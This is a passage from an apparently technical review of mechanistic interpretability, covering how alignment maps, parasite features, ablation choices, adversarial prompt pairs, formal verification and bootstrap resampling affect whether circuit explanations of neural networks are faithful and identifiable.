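3. For every layer and every possible output, some activation of that layer leads to that output. This can fail in theory, because a language model's final layer may be too narrow to make every token the top choice, but it seems to hold in practice.
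4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in an order that respects the algorithm's, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of every network that solves it.

The two-input network above shows how this can happen. One algorithm for its task has a single variable $V$, which records whether the two inputs differ, and answers True if $x_1=1$ and $V=0$. The algorithm is right on all four inputs, but the network adds two numbers and compares the sum with a threshold, without ever computing whether its inputs differ. Suppose the alignment map gives each of the network's four possible activations two new coordinates, as follows.

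| Input | Network's answer | First coordinate ($V$) | Second coordinate ($x_1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | False | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | False | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | False | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | True | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the base input is $(1,0)$ and we swap in the first coordinate from $(0,0)$. The new coordinates are 0 and 1, which belong to the activation for $(1,1)$, so the network answers True. The algorithm also answers True, because $x_1$ is 1 and $V$ is now 0. The network and the algorithm agree on all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, which no rotation of the hidden units achieves.

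In a bigger problem, a swap can produce a combination of coordinates that matches no ordinary activation. The third assumption then lets the map send that combination to an activation from which the network happens to produce the algorithm's output. To do this, the map must already encode what the network will do from each activation and what the algorithm would output, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. They also stress that the theorem proves only that such a map exists. Training on limited data might not find it.

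### What trained maps can do

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training finds such maps by comparing three kinds: single neurons, the linear maps of ordinary DAS (rotations, with reflections also allowed), and a non-linear map built from a small neural network that is invertible by design.

The network tested on hierarchical equality had three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS work, which suggests that the equality variables are in the earlier layers. With the non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. With the most complex map, accuracy exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights.

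The non-linear map did not fit every algorithm. An algorithm whose only variable copies the first input stayed at around 50% under all three kinds of map. Follow-up experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small for that algorithm.

In the IOI experiment, the high-level model is much simpler than the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Its one variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and that decides which name to output. The networks were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, from a public family with checkpoints saved throughout training. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task. Yet the non-linear map reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These untrained networks can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, and the solution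 must have come from the map.

The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at about training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, including those before the model started to learn the task. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. So we can learn almost nothing about the model from the eight-layer map's high score, but the complexity of the simplest map that works seems to indicate something about what the model has learned.

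Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that tracking the model's ability makes the linear map the right one. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may be learning some of the task too. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting impasse the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in another form, and one who allows more complex maps has no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

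### Parasite features

Linear maps can also produce agreement where there is no mechanism. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes how a map can create a spurious variable by joining two unrelated directions in activation space. The first direction separates the inputs by some property, and the second changes the output when activations move along it. A parasite feature uses the first direction to control movement along the second, although the network itself never connects them.

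One thought experiment starts with an English language model that picks "is" or "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural, then adds a neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. The neuron can't affect anything the model does, but an alignment map can use it to make gender appear to control the verb.

In a made-up example, the gender neuron is $-1$ for "the man" and $1$ for "the woman". Both subjects have the value $-0.5$ along the number direction, and the model writes "are" when this value is above 0. Let $r$ point halfway between the two directions. The subjects differ by 2 in gender and 0 in number, and a swap along $r$ splits this difference evenly, adding 1 to both coordinates of "the man". This moves it from $(-1,-0.5)$ to $(0,0.5)$, so the model writes "are".

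A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. A general linear map can read along $r$ and write along another direction $w$:

$$h'=h_b+\langle r,\,h_s-h_b\rangle\,w,\qquad \langle r,w\rangle=1.$$

Suppose the separating direction $u$ and the steering direction $v$ are at right angles. The proof in *Parasite Features* then takes $r=u$ and $w=u+\lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is a gain that the map can set freely. The gain must be high enough for a swap between the two classes to carry every activation past the point where the output flips. It must also be low enough that a swap within a class changes no output. Let the classes lie beyond $\pm\delta_u$ along $u$, and let the output flip at $\pm\delta_v$ along $v$. A suitable gain exists if

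$$\frac{m+\delta_v}{2\delta_u}<\frac{g}{k},$$

where $m$ is the farthest that any activation lies from zero along $v$, $g$ is the smallest distance from an activation to a flipping point, and $k$ is the largest difference within a class along $u$. Any property that splits the inputs into two tight, well-separated clusters is therefore a candidate. Rotations can't amplify, so they need wider separation ($\delta_u>m+\delta_v$, along with a condition on the spread within classes), but they are not immune.

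To test this on real models, Sutter, Yao and their co-authors used maps only slightly freer than those of DAS, each consisting of a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates. They trained the maps on a nonsense rule, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. In Pythia 1B, the map gave subject gender strong control over the verb on new sentences. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83, meaning the swap made the intended verb form about 17 times more probable relative to the other, while plain rotations scored 2.03. In GPT-2 medium, plain rotations scored 2.53 and the freer maps 2.46, so restricting the maps to rotations, as is usual, would not have prevented the nonsense rule from appearing to hold in that model.

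This particular rule would fail counterfactual closure anyway, because without a swap the model writes "is" after "the woman", where the rule predicts "are".

The other case is harder to dismiss. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and one explanation, taken from a public benchmark for interpretability methods, is that it uses a carry variable, which is on when the units digits add up to more than 9. If so, copying the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but the slightly freer map could. Since Llama also does the ordinary sums correctly, the explanation passes with and without interventions when that map is used.

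Further checks suggest that it is still wrong. Maps of the same kind could make the carry shift the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 with at least 96.6% accuracy, even though no sensible way of adding has a carry worth 7. Removing the map's two dimensions from the layer lowered Llama's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%, though self-repair could hide some of the damage. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was also at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas the two lined up for genuine number agreement in Pythia. These checks don't rule out a carry variable in Llama, which may store one non-linearly.

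### Subspace illusions and activations outside the natural range

*Parasite Features* recounts an earlier dispute about a similar problem, in which Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that combines two orthogonal directions. One separates the inputs, but later layers ignore it. The other can change the output but is dormant, meaning it stays at zero on ordinary inputs. Patching along a direction between the two activates the dormant one and changes the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues considered this unfaithful because it relies on a part of the activations that the network doesn't use.

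Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation in an early layer can lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions is not in itself a fault. Whether or not Wu and colleagues are right, the objection to parasite features is that the network doesn't connect the separating direction to the steering direction. This objection applies even if the network uses the separating direction for something else and the steering direction is active on ordinary inputs.

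The illusion does show a separate problem: an intervention can push activations into states that no input produces. In the made-up example above, the swap leaves the gender neuron at 0, a value that neither subject gives it. Grant and colleagues call such states divergent representations. They treat the divergence as harmless if it stays in directions that don't affect later layers, and as pernicious if it activates normally inactive pathways. *Parasite Features* also discusses their work.

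A researcher studying only ordinary behaviour could discard any test that pushes activations outside their natural range, but one studying weight edits can't, because an edit may produce such activations. It seems better to report how far each intervention moves the activations. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) does something similar when steering a model, capping each edit at roughly the size of the larger changes that ordinary swaps produce at the same place.

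A range check would also miss some false explanations. Under the strange algorithm for the two-input network, every swap produces one of the four ordinary activations. A parasite feature can likewise change an activation to a value that the model often produces on other inputs.

### Which safeguards help

Restricting the map is the most common safeguard. On Pythia, the score tracked learning when the map was restricted but was always near 100% when it wasn't. However, Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and a method that assumes linear storage may overlook variables like these. They advise deciding case by case and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage.

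Testing on held-out data helps detect memorisation. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map for the IOI task on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, a problem that a test on new prompts with familiar names had not revealed. But testing on new words does not expose a parasite feature, because its separating direction applies to the whole category, including words outside the training data. *Parasite Features* includes a map that makes the topic of a review (food or entertainment) control whether Llama calls it positive or negative. A swap still made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other on nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data.

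Controls differ in what they can rule out. Muratore and Mathis compare trained subspaces with random ones of the same size. For a variable that represents the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, random subspaces of Gemma 2 2B score 33% on average across layers, and DAS scores 77%. The difference shows that the choice of subspace matters, but it doesn't show how much of the score comes from training, because the random subspaces were not trained. Training the same kind of map on a randomly initialised network is a stricter control, and it revealed the problem with the eight-layer map on Pythia. For a network that does solve the task, the most useful control is probably to train the map on a rule that must be false, such as one in which the carry is worth 7.

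Muratore and Mathis also change where the labels come from. In DAS, the high-level model supplies the correct answer for each swap, so a powerful map can learn the task from those labels. In their method, the researcher specifies only the possible answers and how a swap should affect them. For a multiple-choice question, the possible answers are the four option labels, and the swap should make the model choose the same position in the base question as it chose in the source question. The target is the unedited model's probabilities for the source question's options, even when the model is wrong.

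Muratore and Mathis tested this on school science questions, of which Gemma 2 2B answers about 80% correctly. In 111 test pairs, the model had answered the source question wrongly. After a swap in the subspace trained on the model's own answers, the model gave the same wrong choice on the base question in 85.9% of these pairs, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. Labels from the model therefore keep the map closer to what the network represents, rather than what the task requires. They don't rule out parasite features, and Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that a subspace can pass their test through an unrelated pathway.

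A follow-up test by Muratore and Mathis shows what a restricted map can reveal. They trained linear subspaces for the position of the correct option on questions with one kind of label, froze them, and changed the labels. With lowercase letters in both questions, the intervention moved the model's answer on the base question to the source's position every time. With digits in the source question only, it did so in 92% to 96% of cases. With digits in the base question, it did so in only 45% to 49%, even though the model answers 95% of such questions correctly. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the model does not rely on this subspace alone when the options are numbered. A map flexible enough to fit anything could have learned to cover numbered questions as well, which would have hidden the model's reliance on something else.

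### What an alignment map must satisfy

The definition of closure in the previous section requires researchers to declare the alignment map but does not restrict how they obtain it. These results suggest that researchers should also fix the family of maps and the size of the subspace before training, and report how well the same family does on a randomly initialised copy of the network and on a few rules that are certainly false. If it does equally well on these controls, agreement on the real explanation is very weak evidence for that explanation. The eight-layer map on Pythia and the two-coordinate map on Llama's carry both fail this test.

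The admissible interventions should include removing the subspace. If the carry were really stored in those two dimensions, erasing them should leave Llama unable to tell when to carry, and many of its sums should be off by 10. An explanation that predicts the effect of swaps but not of removal would mislead a developer who wants to delete a behaviour.

After a weight edit or refactoring, a researcher may have to find the variables again, and the easiest way is to train a new map. If the map is flexible enough, this can succeed even when the edit destroyed the mechanism, because such maps also succeed on networks that never had the mechanism. So either the old map has to work on the changed network, or the new one has to come from a family of maps that fail when the mechanism is absent.

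## Whether a circuit stays faithful when the patched values change

To score a circuit, a researcher has to choose values for the components outside it. Wang and colleagues set these components to average values when they measured the IOI circuit's faithfulness at 87%. The components don't hold those averages in normal use, and after an edit they may hold values that nobody tested. If the score changes a lot with the values, it partly measures the researcher's choice of values.

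### How far the score moves

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. Some replaced the output of whole components and others replaced single connections. They also differed in the replacement values, the token positions they covered, and whether they destroyed the behaviour in a clean run or restored it in a corrupt one.

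Miller and his co-authors then rescored the IOI circuit by several of these methods. If $\ell_M(x)$ is the full model's logit difference on prompt $x$, and $\ell_C(x)$ is the logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated, the score is

$$100\times\frac{\ell_C(x)}{\ell_M(x)}.$$

A score below 0% means that the ablated model prefers the wrong name, and a score above 100% means that it prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. The IOI circuit can score below 0% or above 100%, depending on the ablation method. Taking replacement values from one other prompt, instead of an average, lowered the score. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it, and the version that best matches how Wang and colleagues specified their circuit had a median score well over 100%.

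Smaller decisions also affected the score, which rose with the number of prompts in the reference average and was higher for one order of the names than for the other. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, and averaging the percentages for individual prompts instead gives a much higher figure. Scores on individual prompts vary widely, and a few reach tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts is close to zero. So the circuit matches the model on average partly because large overshoots cancel large undershoots.

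The importance of the replacement value is easy to see in a tiny transformer whose weights are compiled from a short program, because the correct circuit is already known. One such program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". In the compiled network, one connection from the input to an attention head carries only information about position, which is the same in every prompt. The connection looks unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

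An earlier study treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and graded three search algorithms against it, although the algorithms relied on resampling. They appeared to make mistakes, but when Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. A researcher should use zero ablation if the IOI circuit is meant to include the computation that determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if that computation is taken as given. This answer is reasonable for describing a network but helps much less with changing one, because an edit can disturb the computation the researcher took as given.

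### The worst pairs of prompts

Averages also hide the prompts on which a circuit fails. To find them, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested the IOI circuit and two others. The docstring circuit predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" so that the second year is later than the first.

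For each task, they took 1,000 prompts and 1,000 patch prompts, which supply the values for everything outside the circuit, and tested all one million pairs. They measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's next-token predictions, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. They also ran a milder version with patch prompts closer to the original. For IOI, the place and object stayed the same and only the names changed.

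| Circuit | Mean, any patch prompt | Worst, any patch prompt | Mean, matched | Worst, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The IOI explanation gives no role to the place or the object, yet letting them vary raises the mean KL divergence almost ninefold. Some of that increase may not count against the circuit, because KL divergence covers every token in the vocabulary, while Wang and colleagues claimed only to explain the preference for one name over another.

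In one of the worst cases, the prompt has Tiffany and Sean going to the house, where Sean gives a basketball to someone. The full model predicts "Tiffany". In the patch prompt, Samuel and Adam are in a garden while Daniel gives away a drink. When the components outside the circuit take their values from this patch prompt, the output becomes "them", which fits the patch prompt, so those components evidently carry enough information to decide the output. The circuit can still fail when the prompts are matched. When Jacob gives a necklace in a scene with Stephen, the model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob", the name it is supposed to suppress.

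uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects activate components outside the IOI circuit, because kisses and necklaces do especially badly. Six of the ten worst unmatched pairs involve one or the other, but the remaining four involve a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the patch prompt mentions only men, so gender may matter at least as much as romance. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share a single patch prompt, and the circuit often answers with that prompt's parameter "file" even though the original function has no such parameter. The greater-than circuit held up much better, and its top answer agreed with the model's even in its ten worst cases.

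They also calculated that such a test needs 1,282 independent pairs to give an upper bound on the 95th percentile of the divergence with 95% confidence, allowing a margin of one percentage point. But no number of random samples can bound the worst case without further assumptions.

### A benchmark with fixed counterfactuals

To deal with this sensitivity to the patched values, the MIB benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) supplies each test prompt with fixed counterfactual prompts, from which the patched values come. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the IOI task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name rather than simply producing the indirect object.

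The benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Its faithfulness score is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a logit difference between the answers to the original and counterfactual prompts, $N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit.

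Mueller and his co-authors compute $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and summarize the curve in two ways. The area under the curve rewards methods for finding components that help with the task. The area between the curve and the line $f=1$ penalizes departures from the model in either direction. A private test set for IOI uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

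These rules let researchers compare search methods fairly, and the second area removes one way a high score can mislead. But Mueller and colleagues deliberately hold the counterfactuals constant, whereas the adversarial tests varied them. A circuit that scores well under MIB's counterfactuals could still fail under others.

### Proving agreement over a range of values

A researcher can require a circuit to agree with the full network across a range of patched values instead of only at fixed ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this with a neural network verifier. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition that the output should never meet. It tries either to prove that no input in the region produces such an output or to find an input that does, though it may run out of time first.

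Write $G$ for the network, $C$ for the circuit and $\bar C$ for everything outside it. Let $f_C(x\mid\bar C=\alpha)$ be the output on input $x$ when the components outside the circuit have the values $\alpha$. A circuit is input-robust on a region $Z$, for one fixed choice of $\alpha$, if

$$\|f_C(z\mid\bar C=\alpha)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }z\in Z.$$

Patching-robustness keeps the input fixed and varies the patched values instead. Let $\mathcal H_{\bar C}(Z)$ be the set of values that the outside components take on inputs in $Z$. A circuit is patching-robust for input $x$ if

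$$\|f_C(x\mid\bar C=\alpha)-f_G(x)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }\alpha\in\mathcal H_{\bar C}(Z).$$

In both definitions $\delta$ applies to the worst case, which is the kind of tolerance that counterfactual closure needs.

In the network with two units that copy the same input, the claimed circuit $\{h_1\}$ passed the zero-ablation test but is not patching-robust over the two inputs. If the input is 0 and $h_2$ takes its value from a run on input 1, the output becomes 1, although the full network outputs 0 on input 0. The patched value affects the output through $h_2$, a path outside the claimed circuit that zero-ablation did not detect.

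A standard verifier checks a single network, but both definitions compare a circuit with the network it came from. Hadad et al. therefore join the two into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. To check input-robustness, they put a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input and fix the copy's missing components at $\alpha$. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs.

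The check for patching-robustness runs the full network in one half on some $z$ in the region and the circuit in the other half on $x$. Extra wiring copies the values of the outside components from the full network into the circuit's half. The verifier lets $z$ range over the whole region and compares the circuit's output with the full network's known output on $x$.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network, works backwards from the last layer, and deletes a component only if the verifier can prove that what remains still meets the definition.

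### What the certified circuits look like

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four small vision networks, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TaxiNet (synthetic runway images, from which the network predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft). The components are neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others. The researchers looked for circuits by zero patching, mean patching and proof, then used the verifier to check how many of the circuits found by zero or mean patching were patching-robust.

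| Network | Components | Robust, found by zero patching | Robust, found by mean patching | Average size: zero / mean / certified | Seconds per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 5,409 |
| MNIST | 34 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 715 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 2,907 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 176 |

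All the certified circuits are robust by construction. They are also about as small as the others, so on these networks the guarantee takes more time but doesn't require larger circuits. On CIFAR-10, finding a certified circuit takes about an hour and a half, while zero patching takes about a tenth of a second.

The percentages exclude checks that timed out, which were 31% of checks on CIFAR-10 and 12% on MNIST. Depending on how the missing CIFAR-10 checks would have turned out, the true figure for zero patching could be anywhere from about 32% to 63%, so many circuits fail even at the high end.

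Small changes to the input caused even more failures. Of the circuits that had matched the model on a few sample images, 46.5% were input-robust on CIFAR-10, 27.6% on GTSRB, 19.2% on MNIST and 9.5% on TaxiNet. For MNIST, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. Circuits certified for that range had 15.8 neurons on average, compared with 12.6 for those found by sampling. They kept most of the neurons that sampling had found and added about four more.

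### How much a small neighbourhood can show

The regions in these experiments are neighbourhoods of particular images, and the results depend heavily on the size of the neighbourhoods. On MNIST, Hadad and his co-authors varied how much each pixel could change when they generated patched values.

| Largest pixel change | Robust, zero patching | Robust, mean patching | Average certified size |
|---|---|---|---|
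| 0.005 | 87.0% | 93.0% | 11.3 neurons |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 neurons |
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 23.2 neurons |

If the neighbourhood shrinks to a single image, the patched values are the ones the network would have had anyway, so every circuit is patching-robust, including an empty one. In the two-unit network, $\{h_1\}$ is patching-robust if $h_2$ can only take its value from the same input. Something similar happened in a related MNIST experiment that required both kinds of robustness, where one run returned an empty circuit and the researchers excluded it.

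A certificate for a small neighbourhood proves that small fluctuations outside the circuit don't matter, but not that the circuit can perform the task without the rest of the network. The IOI tests are much harder to pass because their patch prompts change all the names. The size of the change probably also explains why certified MNIST circuits can be smaller than zero-patched ones, since setting a neuron to zero is often a bigger change than the neighbourhood allows.

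Each circuit also covers only a batch of three images, usually from one class, so it doesn't explain how the network recognizes digits or traffic signs in general. In classification, the certificates bound the change in the correct class's logit but not in the other logits. A CIFAR-10 circuit that keeps 65 of 72 filters leaves out little of the network.

The definitions vary the values outside the circuit but never overwrite a component inside it, so they don't guarantee what happens when a developer deletes part of the circuit. They cover only some of the admissible interventions that counterfactual closure would normally include. Scale also limits verification. Verifiers can handle moderately large vision networks, but Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major remaining challenges, and solver proofs about transformers so far depend on keeping the claims tightly bounded.

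### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and his co-authors separate four of them with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six components. Equal values cancel, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is $x_2$. Deleting a component sets it to 0. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

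| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose deletion breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Deleting any single component breaks it | $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Deleting any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2,v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | The network contains no smaller faithful circuit | $\{v_1\}$ |

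The full network is only quasi-minimal, because deleting $v_1$ breaks it but deleting $v_6$ does nothing. (Hadad et al. use $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ as their example, but that circuit is also locally minimal by their definition.) The circuit $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ breaks if we delete only $v_2$ or only $v_3$, because the two cancel each other, but we can safely delete both. We can't delete anything from $\{v_2,v_4\}$ without breaking it, although $\{v_1\}$ does the same job with one component.

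The stronger guarantees require more verifier checks. For a network with $n$ components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit after roughly $\log n$ checks. Repeated passes that try removing each remaining component find a locally minimal circuit after at most about $n^2$ checks.

The circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2,v_4\}$ both output $x_2$ on every input, so their behaviour alone gives no reason to prefer one. Overwriting components in the intact network shows that both are incomplete explanations. Flipping either $v_1$ or $v_2$ flips the output, but $\{v_1\}$ omits $v_2$ and $\{v_2,v_4\}$ omits $v_1$. A developer who trusted the smallest circuit would expect deleting $v_2$ to be harmless, but the deletion would break the network.

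### When adding a component breaks a circuit

A test of faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The usual tests need not be monotonic, even though adding components brings the circuit closer to the full network. In the XOR network with zero patching, $\{v_1\}$ is faithful, $\{v_1,v_2\}$ is not, and $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ is faithful again.

If the faithfulness test is monotonic, a single pass of deletions ends at a subset-minimal circuit, which has no smaller faithful circuit inside it. If the search stopped at a circuit that did contain a smaller faithful one, adding components back to the smaller circuit would keep it faithful, so the search would have found at least one more component to delete. Without monotonicity, the search can stop at a circuit like $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ that isn't subset-minimal.

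A combined test checks whether the circuit agrees with the network for every input in a region $Z$ and, at the same time, for every set of patched values from a region $Z'$. Hadad et al. prove that this test is monotonic if $Z'$ contains $Z$ and the activations that inputs in $Z'$ can produce are closed under concatenation. Closure means that if we take the values of some components from one input and the values of others from a second input, a single input in $Z'$ must produce the whole combination.

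Suppose we add a component $c$ to a circuit. On input $z$, $c$ now takes its value from $z$, while the components still outside the circuit take theirs from another input $z'$. If some single input in $Z'$ produces this combination of values, it was already an allowed patch for the smaller circuit, so the smaller circuit's certificate also covers the larger one.

The XOR network violates the condition because $v_2$ and $v_3$ are always equal, so no input gives $v_2=0$ and $v_3=1$. If all the patched values come from one input, $\{v_1\}$ passes because the other components cancel in pairs. $\{v_1, v_2\}$ fails because $v_2$ follows the actual input while $v_3$ follows the patch. If the patched values can come from different inputs, $\{v_1\}$ fails too. Only circuits that contain all of $v_1$ to $v_5$ pass, with or without $v_6$. The test is now monotonic, but the smallest faithful circuit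 has grown from one component to five.

Real networks almost never meet the condition. In an ordinary layered network, the first layer's activations determine the second layer's. If we take first-layer activations from one image and second-layer activations from another, a single input can produce both only if the two images give the same second-layer activations. The condition can therefore hold throughout a region only if the second layer and everything after it are constant there. All four tested networks have components in successive layers, and Hadad and his co-authors do not check the condition on any of them.

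The test may still be monotonic in practice, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the tolerance $\delta$ leaves some slack. An experiment on 50 MNIST images supports this indirectly. The researchers looked for small sets of components whose removal breaks the full network. If the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each such set, which gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. None of the circuits they found was smaller than that limit, and some matched it.

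Wang and colleagues' results show that the standard score for language models is not monotonic in circuit size. With a tolerance of 0.2, their naive IOI circuit would pass with a gap of 0.1, and the larger full circuit would fail with a gap of 0.46.

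## Whether repeated discovery finds the same circuit

The XOR network with six components had several faithful circuits, and their behaviour gave no reason to prefer one. If language models are similar, a researcher who repeats a search may get a different circuit each time. How much this matters depends on whether she claims that repeated searches find the same edges, that the circuits they find are interchangeable in function, or that they all implement one algorithm. Evidence for one claim can be weak evidence for the others, because circuits with different edges may run the same algorithm, and a single circuit may be open to several interpretations.

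### Counting every explanation of a small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, meaning that only one explanation meets the field's own criteria. They used networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. Their main example computes the XOR of two inputs and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

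Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by running every subnetwork with all other nodes and edges removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds its two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four input pairs. It is an OR gate if anything above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. They accepted an interpretation if every gate fitted the activations and the gates feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

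They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searching for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate gates. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

The 85 circuits conflict less than their number suggests, because some contain others and one is the whole network. The two algorithms are harder to reconcile, because they have different intermediate steps and both pass a causal test perfectly.

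As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found none. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Beyond XOR, a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

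These networks are far simpler than a language model, and nobody can enumerate the circuits of a transformer. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

### How much the circuit depends on the sample

In language models, researchers can repeat a search on different prompts and compare the results. They usually measure the overlap between two sets of edges, $A$ and $B$, with the Jaccard index:

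$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If two circuits have 10 edges each and share 7, they have 13 distinct edges in total, so $J=7/13\approx 0.54$. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no shared edges score 0.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this overlap for EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a widely used search method. The exact effect of an edge on one prompt is the change in output when only that edge takes its value from a corrupted prompt. Measuring this separately for every edge takes a lot of compute, so edge attribution patching estimates it by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the output. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted prompts, which handles non-linear effects better. It then averages each edge's scores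 over all prompts, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges.

Edges near the cut-off can easily drop out when the prompts change. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts is often about half its mean. When the effect is estimated with plain edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeds the mean.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset (random draws with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others are missing) and searched for a circuit in each. The mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561 across models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index would share about 72% of their edges. Freshly generated datasets gave a higher mean of 0.790, perhaps because a bootstrap sample typically omits more than a third of the prompts and so contains less information.

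The table below shows the mean Jaccard index under bootstrap resampling, with the circuit error in brackets. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's. Subject–verb agreement is the task of choosing a verb form that matches a singular or plural noun.

| Model | Greater-than | IOI | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 (0.11) | 1.00 (0.08) |
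| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.66 (0.80) |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.69 (0.75) |

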